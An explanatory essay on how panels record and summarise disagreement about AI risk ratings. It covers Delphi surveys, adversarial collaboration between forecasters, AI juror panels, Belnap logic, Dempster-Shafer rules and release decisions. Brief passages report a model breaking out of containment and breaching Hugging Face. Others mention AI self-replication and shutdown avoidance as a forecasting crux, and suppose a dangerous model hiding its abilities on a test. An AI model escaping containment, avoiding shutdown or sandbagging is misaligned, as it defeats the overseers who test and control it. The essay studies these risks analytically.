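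Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts "diverge sharply" on the probability of catastrophe. They also suggest that the averaged distributions, which put substantial weight on both the middle and the top of the scale, reflect uncertainty about the size of the harm. Readers can't establish that from an averaged distribution, just as they can't use one to distinguish panel B from panel C.

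Some of the spread probably comes from the rubric. The survey asked how likely each level of harm was over five years. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the charts, experts were to use the highest level if a risk could cause several types of harm. On fraud, one expert wrote that AI scams already exceed the catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently after dividing the rubric's $100 billion by five. Another, thinking of physical harm from an attack on infrastructure, gave a 5% chance to severe harm, one level below catastrophic. These two experts were judging different kinds of harm, and their comments date from the second or third round. A third expert asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would happen without AI.

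Public accounts of the results left out most of this. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, says that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, and adds that such a level would be intolerable under most risk-governance frameworks. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the same figure as something "the experts said". The paper qualifies the numbers in a footnote, which describes them as averages of belief and 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, and warns that small changes to the rubric could move some risks across that level. For false information, one of the five most severe risks, the interval of 8.9% to 18.1% includes values below 10%.

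The choice of panel also matters. The researchers point out that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, although they set a much higher threshold for a catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths instead of 1 million.

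### Adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that Delphi could not. In this method, people who disagree work together to find out why and try to identify evidence that would change their minds. The main attempt to use it on AI risk is only modestly encouraging.

It grew out of a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran in 2022. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, describes how 169 people forecast catastrophic risks in four stages of deliberation. They included 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", who have excellent records of predicting world events. The AI experts' median chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. (Saeri and colleagues cite the tournament for "roughly a 3% chance", which leaves out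 the superforecasters.)

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the follow-up, which brought together 22 people from opposing camps in April and May 2023. The concerned camp consisted of AI experts, and the sceptical camp mostly of superforecasters. The participants read each other's arguments, discussed them over eight weeks, and estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

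| Camp | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the gap between the two camps' estimates narrowed from 24.9 points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned camp lowered its estimate. The researchers did not consider this a substantial move by either side. They found moderate evidence that the camps disagreed because they had different long-term expectations and different broader worldviews, such as how much proof an unprecedented event requires. They found moderate evidence against two other explanations, that the camps had misunderstood each other or not engaged properly, and that they expected different things to happen by 2030.

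The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

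The small effect follows from arithmetic. Each camp's current estimate is the average of what it would believe after a "yes" and after a "no", weighted by the probability it gives each answer. If both camps give a "yes" the same probability, today's gap between them is the same weighted average of the two future gaps. The expected change in the gap is then zero, as long as the concerned camp would remain the more worried one after either answer.

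A crux can be expected to narrow the gap when the camps disagree about the answer. Suppose the concerned camp gives "yes" a 50% chance, and would move its risk estimate to 26% after a "yes" or 14% after a "no". The sceptics give "yes" a 10% chance, and would move theirs to 1.02% or 0.02%. The gap would then be about 25 points after a "yes" and 14 after a "no". An outsider who gave "yes" a 30% chance, midway between the camps, would expect a gap of 17.3 points, compared with 19.9 today. The real camps had similar expectations about the near future, so no question about it could do much to distinguish between them.

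They were closer still on a longer timescale. When the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a collapse in population or well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned camp's was 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result, which suggests that much of the dispute is about when AI could do serious damage. A survey that asked only about 2100 would have missed this, but the thousand-year question also counted milder outcomes, so the two questions are not directly comparable.

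The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of information or exposure to other views can't be the main cause, since the participants had plenty of both and hardly changed their views. A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann helps explain why they still disagreed. It states that rational people cannot disagree if they begin with identical priors and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and it probably didn't hold here. The two camps seem to have started with different views of how often the world changes drastically.

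This evidence comes from 22 people in the spring of 2023. AI has changed a great deal since then, and Axios reported in July 2026 that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same people might give very different estimates now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* data list each participant's conditional forecasts by alias and camp, so readers could compare what participants said would change their minds with what has happened.

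Adversarial collaborations can be useful even when nobody switches sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some in the last group had learned the conditions under which each side's theory held. The AI collaboration similarly ruled out some explanations for the gap and made others more likely.

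### Panels of AI judges

Software developers have begun to automate discussion rounds. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes a system for testing AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out tasks. Several AI "jurors" with different personas score the same record of an agent's behaviour. The software flags the metrics on which they disagree and sends those back for another vote. It also links the scores to particular turns in the conversation so that people can check them.

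*MediHive*, a panel of AI agents for medical questions, works in a similar way. Each agent posts an answer, and then all of them count the votes. If the most popular answer gets less than a set share of the votes, such as 80%, the agents debate for a fixed number of cycles, such as two. Otherwise they skip the debate.

Sending only the disputed items to another round saves time and money, and it shows a human reviewer where to look. But disagreement is an imperfect sign of error. Jurors built on the same model may all make the same mistake, and then they agree at once and the item doesn't go to another round. A team could catch some of these cases by sending a random sample of the agreed items too, preferably with people or a different model as jurors.

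Repeated voting can also produce agreement by chance. Suppose five jurors each vote at random on whether a reply is safe. At least four of them (80%) will agree on 37.5% of items. If the software allows up to two more votes on the items that fall short, 76% of all items will reach 80% agreement by the end, although no juror has learned anything. Real AI jurors do not vote at random, and a debate may bring out good arguments, but a final agreement rate still means little without the rate on the first vote.

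### Telling clarification from conformity

In their comments, some experts in the Delphi study explained why they had changed their minds. One raised their rating of the responsibility of companies that deploy AI because "expert input clarified" that these companies choose how content reaches users. Another gave more weight to competitive dynamics after reading how a race between companies could lead them to cut corners on safety. Other experts kept their ratings. One, who considered every actor highly vulnerable to false information, wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating."

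These comments make it unlikely that the panel merely conformed, but they don't rule out some conformity. The researchers chose three to five comments per risk, partly for being clear and distinctive. Someone who moved a rating towards the median because the chart made it look odd would have little to write, and would probably not be quoted. The final consensus rates don't show how much conformity there was either, since some of that agreement may have existed in the first round.

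An experiment could separate the effect of seeing other panellists' reasons from the effect of seeing their ratings. After the first round, the organiser would randomly divide the panel into three groups, show one only the reasons, another only the ratings and the third nothing, then ask everyone to rate again. If the group that saw only ratings converged as much as the group that saw only reasons, argument would explain little of the convergence. The third group would show how much ratings change when people simply answer twice. With 120 experts rating a single risk, each group would have 40 people, enough to detect a large difference.

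Current evidence supports discussion most strongly when assessors have misunderstood the question or hold information that others lack, and much less when they differ in worldview. The fraud example suggests that even a well-run Delphi can leave basic misunderstandings in place if the organiser keeps the same rubric throughout. Once the comments show that some experts are counting yearly financial losses and others are imagining deaths, the organiser would probably do better to split the question in two and collect fresh, independent ratings of each part than to run another round on the same question.

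## Records that keep contested ratings apart from agreed ones

A panel may still be divided after discussion, so a useful record keeps each assessor's original answer beside the final rating. Anyone can then work out whether the item's rating is contested or agreed.

Some AI researchers already keep part of such a record. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), reviewers judged 120 customer-service conversations handled by AI agents and disagreed about 62 of them. The reviewers met to settle each disagreement, but the researchers kept the original labels and recorded a written reason for each case that was settled. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to risks, also stores its final labels separately from the individual labels.

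### The fields of a record

| Field | What to write | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question | The item, the version of the rubric, the time period and the safeguards to assume | Comparing one expert's yearly losses with another's five-year total |
| Ratings | Each assessor's first answer and any later change | Presenting agreement that came from discussion as independent |
| Confidence | A probability for each level | Mistaking panel C for panel A |
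| Evidence seen | Test reports, private data, the assessor's own experiments | Treating five readers of one report as five sources |
| Reasons | A sentence or two from each assessor | Missing that two matching ratings depend on different premises |
| Date | The day of each rating | Applying an old rating to an updated model |
| Abstentions | Who did not reply, and who replied "don't know" | Counting a blank as a "no" |
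| Status | One of the four states, with the rule that produced it | Leaving readers to guess what "agreed" means |

If the organisation also needs one official rating, that belongs in a field of its own, with the name of whoever chose it.

A rating question often needs to be split into parts. The reviewers of the customer-service conversations judged separately whether the agent had handled the request correctly and whether it had followed company policy, and the researchers worked out an overall verdict from those answers. If the reviewers had been asked only for an overall verdict, two who both said "fail" might have had different faults in mind.

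Organisers should also keep the items that nobody could settle, because dropping them makes the assessors look more in agreement than they were. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a plan to keep such items as "diagnostic-ambiguity cases". AURA-Eval dropped eight of its 251 items but reports how many of the eight came from each part of the test.

Here is the record for the four panels that all reported "3". Suppose they answered the same question on the same day: how severe will the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks be over the next five years, without new safeguards? The evidence and reasons are invented.

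| Field | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C | Panel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| Confidence | Each gives 100% to their own level | Each gives 100% to their own level | Each gives 20% to every level | Not stated |
| Evidence seen | The same test report | The same test report; two also ran their own tests | The same test report | The test report |
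| Reasons | "Similar attacks have caused a few deaths" | From "defenders will adapt" (1) to "one attack could shut down a continent's power" (5) | "There are no records to go on" | None |
| Abstentions | None | None | None | Two never opened the form; two answered "don't know" |
| Status | Agreed | Contested | Shared uncertainty | Not assessed |

### A rule for assigning the status

The rule below uses a margin and a minimum number of answers, set here at one level and three answers. If an assessor gives probabilities for the levels, their rating is the median of that distribution. An assessor counts as unsure if they put more than 20% probability on levels more than one away from their rating.

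1. If at least two assessors answered the same question and their highest and lowest ratings differ by more than the margin, the item is contested.
2. Otherwise, if fewer than the minimum number answered, it is not assessed.
3. Otherwise, if most of those who answered are unsure, it is a case of shared uncertainty.
4. Otherwise, it is agreed.

Panel B stops at step 1 because its ratings are four levels apart. Panel D has one answer and stops at step 2. In panel C, each assessor puts 40% on levels 1 and 5, each two levels from their rating of 3, so the panel stops at step 3. Panel A reaches step 4. If the organiser never asked about confidence, step 3 is impossible, and the accurate entry is "agreed, confidence not recorded".

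The order of the steps matters for small panels. If only two people answer, and they give ratings of 1 and 5, the item is already contested, because more answers can't bring the highest and lowest ratings closer together. A rule that counted answers first would label the item "not assessed" and hide a dispute that the organiser knew about. Two matching answers don't establish agreement, because the next person to answer might disagree.

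Changing the margin changes the result for the middling cases.

| Ratings | No margin | Margin of 1 | Margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed |
| 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 | Contested | Agreed | Agreed |
| 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | Contested | Contested | Agreed |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Contested | Contested | Contested |

*AgentBoundary* (2026), a safety test for AI agents that use tools, reports both exact agreement and agreement within one point on its scales from 0 to 3, because a one-point difference often reflects how strictly people judge severity rather than a real difference of opinion. That is a reasonable case for a margin of one, but the margin is generous on such a short scale. Two people who chose scores at random would land within one point of each other 62.5% of the time.

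A margin can also hide the disagreement that matters most. If a policy requires extra safeguards at level 4, a panel with ratings of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 is split over whether to add them, even though the ratings count as agreed under a margin of one. The organiser should therefore note any ratings that fall on opposite sides of a threshold, whatever the margin.

If the minimum were one answer, panel D would count as agreed. Three answers are better but still weak evidence of agreement, because a panel that small will often miss a minority view. A minimum of three may be impractical for verdicts on whole models, because often only the developer and one outside reviewer have studied the model in depth. Their verdicts would then be marked "not assessed" even when they matched. A minimum of two is defensible for these verdicts if it is noted in the record.

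Large panels have the opposite problem. Suppose each assessor has an 80% chance of saying 3, a 10% chance of saying 2 and a 10% chance of saying 4. With a margin of one, the item becomes contested as soon as one person says 2 and another says 4. The probability of that is 5% for a panel of three, 15% for five, 41% for ten and 92% for thirty. A panel of more than about ten needs a rule based on the share of ratings that are close together, such as Saeri and colleagues' requirement that 90% lie within one point of the median.

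A single assessor can also determine whether a panel's status is contested or agreed. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a majority label depends on one vote, rankings of AI systems can change if someone drops out. Similarly, under the status rule, a panel with ratings of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 5 is contested, but becomes agreed if the last assessor is removed. Panel B stays contested whoever leaves. An organiser can repeat the calculation, leaving out each assessor in turn, and note whether the status changes.

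Bonagiri and colleagues' own remedy is to estimate how each assessor tends to err, and from that the probability that an answer is wrong, partly right or right. They then assign credit to each level, for example 0, 0.5 and 1, and give the answer the average weighted by those probabilities. This makes rankings steadier, but the credit alone is a poor record because an answer gets 0.5 both when it is certainly partly right and when it is equally likely to be wrong or right. The method also assumes that every item has one correct level, so it treats a difference in values as an assessor's error.

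### Splitting the variance

If assessors give probabilities, the organiser can measure how much of the spread comes from doubt and how much from disagreement:

total variance = average variance within assessors + variance between their means

The algebra is the same as for the squared error of an average. A level's difference from the panel's mean is its difference from the assessor's own mean plus the difference between that mean and the panel's, and the cross terms cancel.

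| Panel | Within assessors | Between assessors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Half split evenly between 1 and 2, half between 4 and 5 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.5 |

Panels B and C have the same total (0 + 2 and 2 + 0), so they differ only in the split. The panel in the last row is mostly divided but also unsure. Panel D has no split because its only assessor had no one to disagree with and did not report any probabilities.

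The split compares only the assessors' means, so it misses some disagreements. Suppose two of four assessors are certain of level 3, and the other two each put 50% on level 1 and 50% on level 5. All four means are 3, so the split is 2 + 0, the same as panel C's. But the first two assessors rule out a catastrophe that the other two consider as likely as not. This panel would even count as agreed under the status rule, because the medians match and only half the panel is unsure.

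The organiser can fix this by comparing whole sets of beliefs, calculating how many levels, on average, one assessor's belief would have to move to match another's. Here the average is two levels, which is over the margin, so the item is contested. For assessors who are certain, this measure equals the difference between their ratings, and for panel C it is zero. The measure can replace the difference in ratings at step 1 whenever assessors give probabilities.

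The split also works badly for yes-or-no questions. For the two assessors who put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and 40%, the variance within assessors averages 0.125 and the variance between them is 0.038. Disagreement makes up only 23% of the total, although one estimate is forty times the other, because a yes-or-no event with a 40% probability always has a variance of 0.24, however much evidence supports the 40%. Printing the two probabilities is better.

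### Four ways to summarise a panel

Most readers won't open a full record, so the organiser also needs a short summary.

| Summary | Panel A | Panel B | Panel C | Panel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram of ratings | Five at 3 | One at each level | Five at 3 | One at 3 |
| Range | 3 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Camps | Five at 3 | No clear camps | Five at 3 | One at 3 |
| Level with a second mark | 3, agreed | 3, contested | 3, shared uncertainty | 3, not assessed |

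A histogram takes almost no extra work, because the organiser already has the counts, and it works well for a single item. It is too big for a table of several hundred items, and it can't distinguish panel A from panel C unless a second chart shows each panel's confidence. When assessors may tick several levels (a response set), the histogram should count ticks instead of people.

The range fits in a table cell, but it depends only on the highest and lowest ratings and omits how many people answered, so panel D looks like panel A.

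Describing camps is the most informative choice for a panel such as 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, because it shows that three assessors expect negligible harm and two expect a catastrophe, and it lets each camp give its reasons. It is also the most work, because someone has to read the reasons and decide who belongs together, which gives that person a lot of influence. Panel B's ratings have no gap, for example, so an organiser could split the panel just below or just above 3 and give either side a majority.

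Of the four summaries, only a level with a second mark separates all the panels, and it takes just a few words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses a similar two-part scale. But the single number in "3, contested" still makes it look as if panel B considers the risk middling, so "1 to 5, contested" is better.

### Belnap's four values

Logicians met a version of this problem in the 1970s. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a database with the entries "the model is dangerous" and "the model is not dangerous" would support every conclusion. The philosopher Nuel Belnap proposed a computer that stores what its sources have told it without trying to decide who is right. Ciucci and Dubois (2019), in *A capacity-based framework encompassing Belnap–Dunn logic for reasoning about multisource information*, describe its four values for a statement:

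- **True:** at least one source affirmed it and none denied it.
- **False:** at least one source denied it and none affirmed it.
- **Both:** at least one source affirmed it and at least one denied it.
- **Neither:** no source affirmed or denied it.

For the statement "the harm will reach at least level 4", Panel B is recorded as "both", because two members affirm it and three deny it. Panel C is recorded as "neither", because no member is sure enough to affirm or deny it. These labels distinguish two panels that would look the same if their ratings were averaged, and each assessor only has to say yes, say no or stay silent.

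But the scheme doesn't count sources. Panels A and D both get "false", although five people denied the statement in panel A and only one in panel D. Panel C gets the same value as a panel where nobody opened the form. A panel of a hundred assessors gets "both" even if only one of them dissents.

Another difficulty arises when the computer combines statements. Suppose assessors disagree about whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack ("both"), and nobody has assessed whether its safeguards would fail ("neither"). Belnap's tables then give "false" to the combined statement that the model could carry out the attack and its safeguards would fail. This is narrowly justified because an assessor who denies the capability also denies the combination, and nobody has affirmed the combination. But a reader who saw only "false" would think the assessors had ruled out the risk.

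In *On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values*, the computer scientist Didier Dubois objects to the whole approach, arguing that it confuses whether a statement is true with what information someone has about it. For example, "the safeguards will fail or they will not" is certainly true, but Belnap's tables give it "neither" if nobody has assessed the safeguards. Wansing and Belnap replied in *Generalized truth values* (2010). The lesson for risk records is to treat the four values as descriptions of what assessors reported, and to avoid calculating with them as if they described the risk.

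Ciucci and Dubois's method calculates safely by keeping the full set of possibilities that each source leaves open and working out the status of any statement from those sets. Suppose one assessor expects level 1 or 2, and another expects level 4 or 5. The statement "at least level 4" is then in conflict, but both assessors reject "level 3". Averaging the midpoints of their ranges would give 3, the only level that both rule out.

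Statuses also lose information when one organisation passes them to another. Suppose a government institute collects results from several panels, and one reports "true" while another reports "both". If the institute records "both", nobody will know that one panel was unanimous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Truth Values and Multilattices* explains that preserving every combination takes 16 values, and that passing those on to another organisation takes 65,536, so sending the original ratings is much simpler.

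Software can apply the idea to AI judges. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) asked a language model separately whether it could verify each statement and whether it could refute it. In one example, the model could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492, because the answer depends on whose discovery counts.

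The researchers then applied the method to 228 statements about medicines and 712 more that software had inferred from them. The method found 92 contradictions, including an inference that opioids are not addictive, and could still reason about the rest. On two sets of factual questions, asking both ways raised a standard accuracy score by about 6 points, but the system left more questions unanswered. A "both" here can come from one model giving contradictory answers, so it should not count as a disagreement between assessors.

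### Sets of probabilities

An organiser can also keep the assessors' probabilities as a set instead of pooling them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee in which each probability is one member's opinion. For the assessors at 1% and 40%, the set is {1%, 40%}. After the worrying test result that multiplied both odds by four, it becomes {3.9%, 72.7%}. Nobody has to choose weights. If every assessor considers two events independent, the set also preserves that judgement, which a linear pool often doesn't.

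Shortening the set to an interval, "1% to 40%", can make disagreement look like ignorance, because a single assessor with little evidence might give the same interval. The encyclopedia gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses, one of whom says that a coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails. The interval is wide because the witnesses disagree, not because evidence is lacking.

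When someone answers "don't know", it is better to leave them out of the set and list them under abstentions than to record their answer as an interval from 0% to 100%. That interval would never narrow, however much evidence arrives, because evidence can't move a probability of 0% or 100%, and the values between them still fill the whole interval after each update.

New evidence can also turn an agreed rating into a contested one. Suppose two assessors agree that there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model would certainly score low on a capability test. They disagree about whether a dangerous model would hide its abilities. One gives this a 90% chance and the other 10%. If the model scores low, their estimates of danger fall to 47% and 9%.

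Neither assessor has reasoned badly. They already disagreed about hiding, but the question about danger did not reveal it. The encyclopedia calls this widening in the range of ratings "dilation" and describes cases where it happens whichever way the evidence turns out. A "contested" or "agreed" status therefore applies only to the evidence available on its date, and the assessors need to rate the item again after an important test.

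Sets of probabilities take more work to collect than single ratings, because every assessor has to give probabilities. When the probabilities in a set support different actions, choosing between those actions requires a separate decision rule.

### Belief functions and Zadeh's objection

Ordinary probabilities require an assessor to divide belief among the levels even if the evidence doesn't. Dempster–Shafer theory lets the assessor give weight, or "mass", to a group of levels. *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* introduces the idea with a doctor considering four causes of jaundice. Some evidence points to a problem inside the liver, which could be hepatitis or cirrhosis, but doesn't favour either.

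In Dempster-Shafer theory, an assessor of AI risk could put a mass of 0.6 on "level 3 or 4" of a five-level scale and 0.4 on the whole scale, meaning "I don't know". The belief function adds up the masses that fall entirely within a claim, so this assessor's belief in "at least level 3" is 0.6. The theory can therefore distinguish someone who has no idea, and puts all the mass on the whole scale, from someone with good evidence that all five levels are equally likely.

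This flexibility makes the answers harder to give and to read. A five-level scale has 31 possible groups of levels, compared with five single levels. Zadeh (1986) writes in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* that the theory, as the literature presents it, "is hard to master".

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh identified a bigger problem in Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine two assessors' masses. The rule multiplies each of one assessor's masses by each of the other's and assigns each product to whatever levels the two answers have in common. The products of answers with no levels in common add up to the conflict mass. The rule discards this mass and divides the remaining masses by 1 minus the conflict, so that they add up to 1.

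Suppose Assessor 1 gives 0.99 to "low" and 0.01 to "medium", while Assessor 2 gives 0.99 to "high" and 0.01 to "medium".

| | Assessor 2: medium (0.01) | Assessor 2: high (0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor 1: low (0.99) | 0.0099, conflict | 0.9801, conflict |
| Assessor 1: medium (0.01) | 0.0001, medium | 0.0099, conflict |

The conflict mass is 0.0099 + 0.9801 + 0.0099 = 0.9999. The only remaining mass is 0.0001 on "medium", which the rule rescales to 0.0001/(1 − 0.9999) = 1. The rule therefore returns "medium" with certainty, although both assessors considered it very unlikely. *A Comparative Analysis of Alternative Rules of Belief Combination* (Uzhga-Rebrov and Kuleshova, 2008) works through the same numbers and calls the result "counter-natural".

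A record that printed only "medium, 100%" would badly mislead readers. If it also printed "conflict mass 0.9999", they would know that the rule had discarded nearly all of the assessors' combined weight. The same problem occurs with less extreme numbers. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* uses masses of 0.9 and 0.1 and also gets 100% for the unlikely option, with a conflict of 0.99. Even if each assessor gave 0.5 to "medium", the rule would return 100% for it, with a conflict of 0.75.

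Defenders of Dempster's rule say the surprising result comes from how Zadeh set up the problem. R Project's *Zadeh Example*, a guide to statistical software, cites R. Haenni for this argument. Assessor 1 gave no mass to "high", which rules it out completely, and Assessor 2 did the same to "low". If both are perfectly reliable, "medium" is the only possibility left.

A small allowance for error changes the result a great deal. If the organiser assumes a 10% chance that each assessor is unreliable, and so moves a tenth of each one's mass to the whole scale, Dempster's rule gives 47% to "low", 47% to "high" and only 1% to "medium", and leaves 5% on the whole scale. The defence is therefore a good one, but it depends on the organiser remembering to make the allowance. Even then, the conflict mass (now 0.81) is the only direct sign in the output that the assessors disagreed.

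Other rules keep the conflict instead of discarding it.

| Rule | Where the 0.9999 goes | Result for Zadeh's example |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's | Nowhere; the rule scales up what is left | Medium: 1 |
| Yager's | The whole scale | Medium: 0.0001; low, medium or high: 0.9999 |
| Smets's | The "empty set", which contains no level | Medium: 0.0001; empty set: 0.9999 |
| The "or" rule | The two levels in dispute | Low or high: 0.9801; low or medium: 0.0099; medium or high: 0.0099; medium: 0.0001 |

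Uzhga-Rebrov and Kuleshova defend Yager's rule because, they say, contradictory experts show a lack of coordinated knowledge. The rule is a poor choice for a risk record because it treats disagreement as ignorance. Its output would be almost the same if two assessors had assigned all their belief to the whole scale. Smets's rule separates disagreement from ignorance, and it suits panels whose rubric may lack the right answer, as happened when Saeri and colleagues asked about the welfare of AI systems. For Zadeh's example, the "or" rule is the easiest to explain, since its main result is "low or high, but probably not medium".

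The conflict mass also has a serious flaw as a measure of disagreement, because it can be high when assessors hold identical beliefs. Each of the five members of panel C puts 0.2 on each of the five levels. For any two of them, the mass on matching levels is 5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the conflict mass is 0.8. Combining all five raises it to 0.9984, almost the same as in Zadeh's example. If they had expressed their doubt by putting all their mass on the whole scale, the conflict mass would have been zero.

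A cut-off on the conflict value can't solve this. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* questions whether it makes sense to reject a result with a conflict of 0.7001 and accept one with 0.6999. Even a well-chosen cut-off would not distinguish panel C from a real dispute, so the organiser should print each assessor's masses beside the conflict value.

### Too many flags, too little privacy

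A flag for every disagreement marks too many items to be useful. In AURA-Eval, three people labelled each of the 243 final items, and their labels split two to one on 67 items and tied on 11. A flag for any disagreement would mark 78 items (32%), while a flag for ties alone would mark 4.5%. The share flagged for any disagreement would be similar on BeaverTails, a set of safety labels for AI outputs. Oesterling and colleagues found that any two AI models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of its items. With three assessors and two possible labels, two of the three pairs conflict in every split, so those rates would mean flags on 15–30% of items.

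In the final stage of *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, a senior researcher reviews an item only if all three workers choose different labels, which happened for 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%). This keeps the number of reviews manageable, but the majority decides every two-to-one split, even if the outvoted worker was the only one to notice a danger. A better compromise would be to keep all the ratings in the data and flag the items where the disagreement could change a decision, such as those with ratings on both sides of a threshold.

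Privacy is harder to protect in small panels. If two people rate a risk and the organiser publishes a mean of 3, the one who said 1 can work out that the other said 5. Replacing names with letters may not help when colleagues can recognise someone from their reasons. An assessor who expects to be recognised may soften a rating that would embarrass an employer or a client.

AgentBoundary's public data leave out assessors' identities and any free-text comments that could contain personal information. The planned release for Adversarial Pragmatics is more restrictive and excludes all individual votes. These omissions protect assessors, but if a release also leaves out vote counts, outsiders can't test another margin, and without comments they can't find out why anyone dissented. Most panels could reasonably publish the counts with paraphrased reasons, give the full record to an auditor, and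 let dissenters sign their own statements.

Readers may take "contested" to mean "unknown". Suppose five assessors rate an item 3, 3, 5, 5 and 5. The rating is contested, but all five expect at least level 3, which on Saeri and colleagues' rubric means that people die. A company that misunderstood the label might wait for more research before acting. The summary should therefore include what the assessors agree on, as in "contested, 3 to 5; all five expect at least level 3".

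An organiser can test the wording before publishing it. They could show one group of readers the bare label and another the longer summary, then ask both groups for the lowest level of harm that any assessor expects.

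## Making a decision while the rating is contested

A company has to either release a model or hold it back, but it can decide while assessors still disagree about how dangerous the model is. It can explain its choice and leave the disagreement on record.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with its stricter safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although it had not determined whether the model was capable enough to need them. Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if later evidence showed that the model did not need them. Its policy at the time required them for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below one. The model's capability was an open question rather than the subject of a reported dispute between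 assessors, but choosing safeguards before settling the rating also works when the rating is contested.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes a similar practice. The company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they did, even without direct evidence. A record of such a decision should keep the words "treated as", because later readers will mistake a precaution for a finding if they see only "above the threshold".

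### Release or delay at 1% and 40%

The two assessors in the earlier example put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and 40%. Suppose a catastrophe would cause 100 units of harm, and delaying the release would prevent it but forfeit 10 units of benefits. The expected loss from releasing the model is then the probability of a catastrophe times 100.

| Probability used | Expected loss from release | Better choice if delay costs 10 | Better choice if delay costs 50 |
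|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor, 1% | 1 | Release | Release |
| Geometric pool, 7.6% | 7.6 | Release | Release |
| Linear pool, 20.5% | 20.5 | Delay | Release |
| Second assessor, 40% | 40 | Delay | Release |

If the loss from delay is 10 units, the assessors recommend opposite actions. Pooling doesn't resolve this, because the two pooled figures also lead to opposite actions. If the loss is 50, both assessors favour release, although their ratings differ as much as before.

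The assessors disagree about whether to release only when the cost of delay is between 1 and 40 units, so a company should estimate that cost before it spends weeks trying to reconcile the ratings. It should record the second assessor's 40% even when both assessors favour release. That assessor still sees a serious risk but considers delay worse. Emergency plans may depend on the figure, and the decision could change if the cost of delay fell.

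Even when assessors agree on a risk's severity, the choice also depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk. If the delay removed only a fifth of it, it would save 8 units by the second assessor's estimate and cost 10, so both assessors would favour release. Saeri and colleagues note that their survey did not measure how easily anyone could reduce each risk, and that a catastrophic risk nobody can reduce may call for a different response from a moderate one that is easy to fix.

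### Four decision rules

| Rule | If delay costs 10 | If delay costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | Tie | Release |
| Let the highest credible rating govern | Delay | Release |
| Minimise the worst expected loss | Delay | Release |
| Permit any act that is best on some assessor's view | Either | Release |

**Majority.** Following the majority assumes that every assessor's judgement is equally good and that the panel is a fair sample of informed opinion. It also ignores how much each assessor thinks is at stake. Suppose a third assessor says 5%, so that the vote is two to one for release when delay costs 10. The two supporters expect release to cost 9 and 5 units less than delay, while the opponent expects it to cost 30 more. An equal-weight average of the three ratings is 15.3%, which favours delay.

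**Highest credible rating.** This rule suits risks where an underestimate would be much worse than an overestimate. It assumes that someone can say which ratings are credible, and it becomes stricter as the panel grows. If each assessor independently has a 5% chance of mistakenly giving a rating high enough to force a delay, the chance that at least one does so is 23% on a panel of five and 64% on a panel of twenty.

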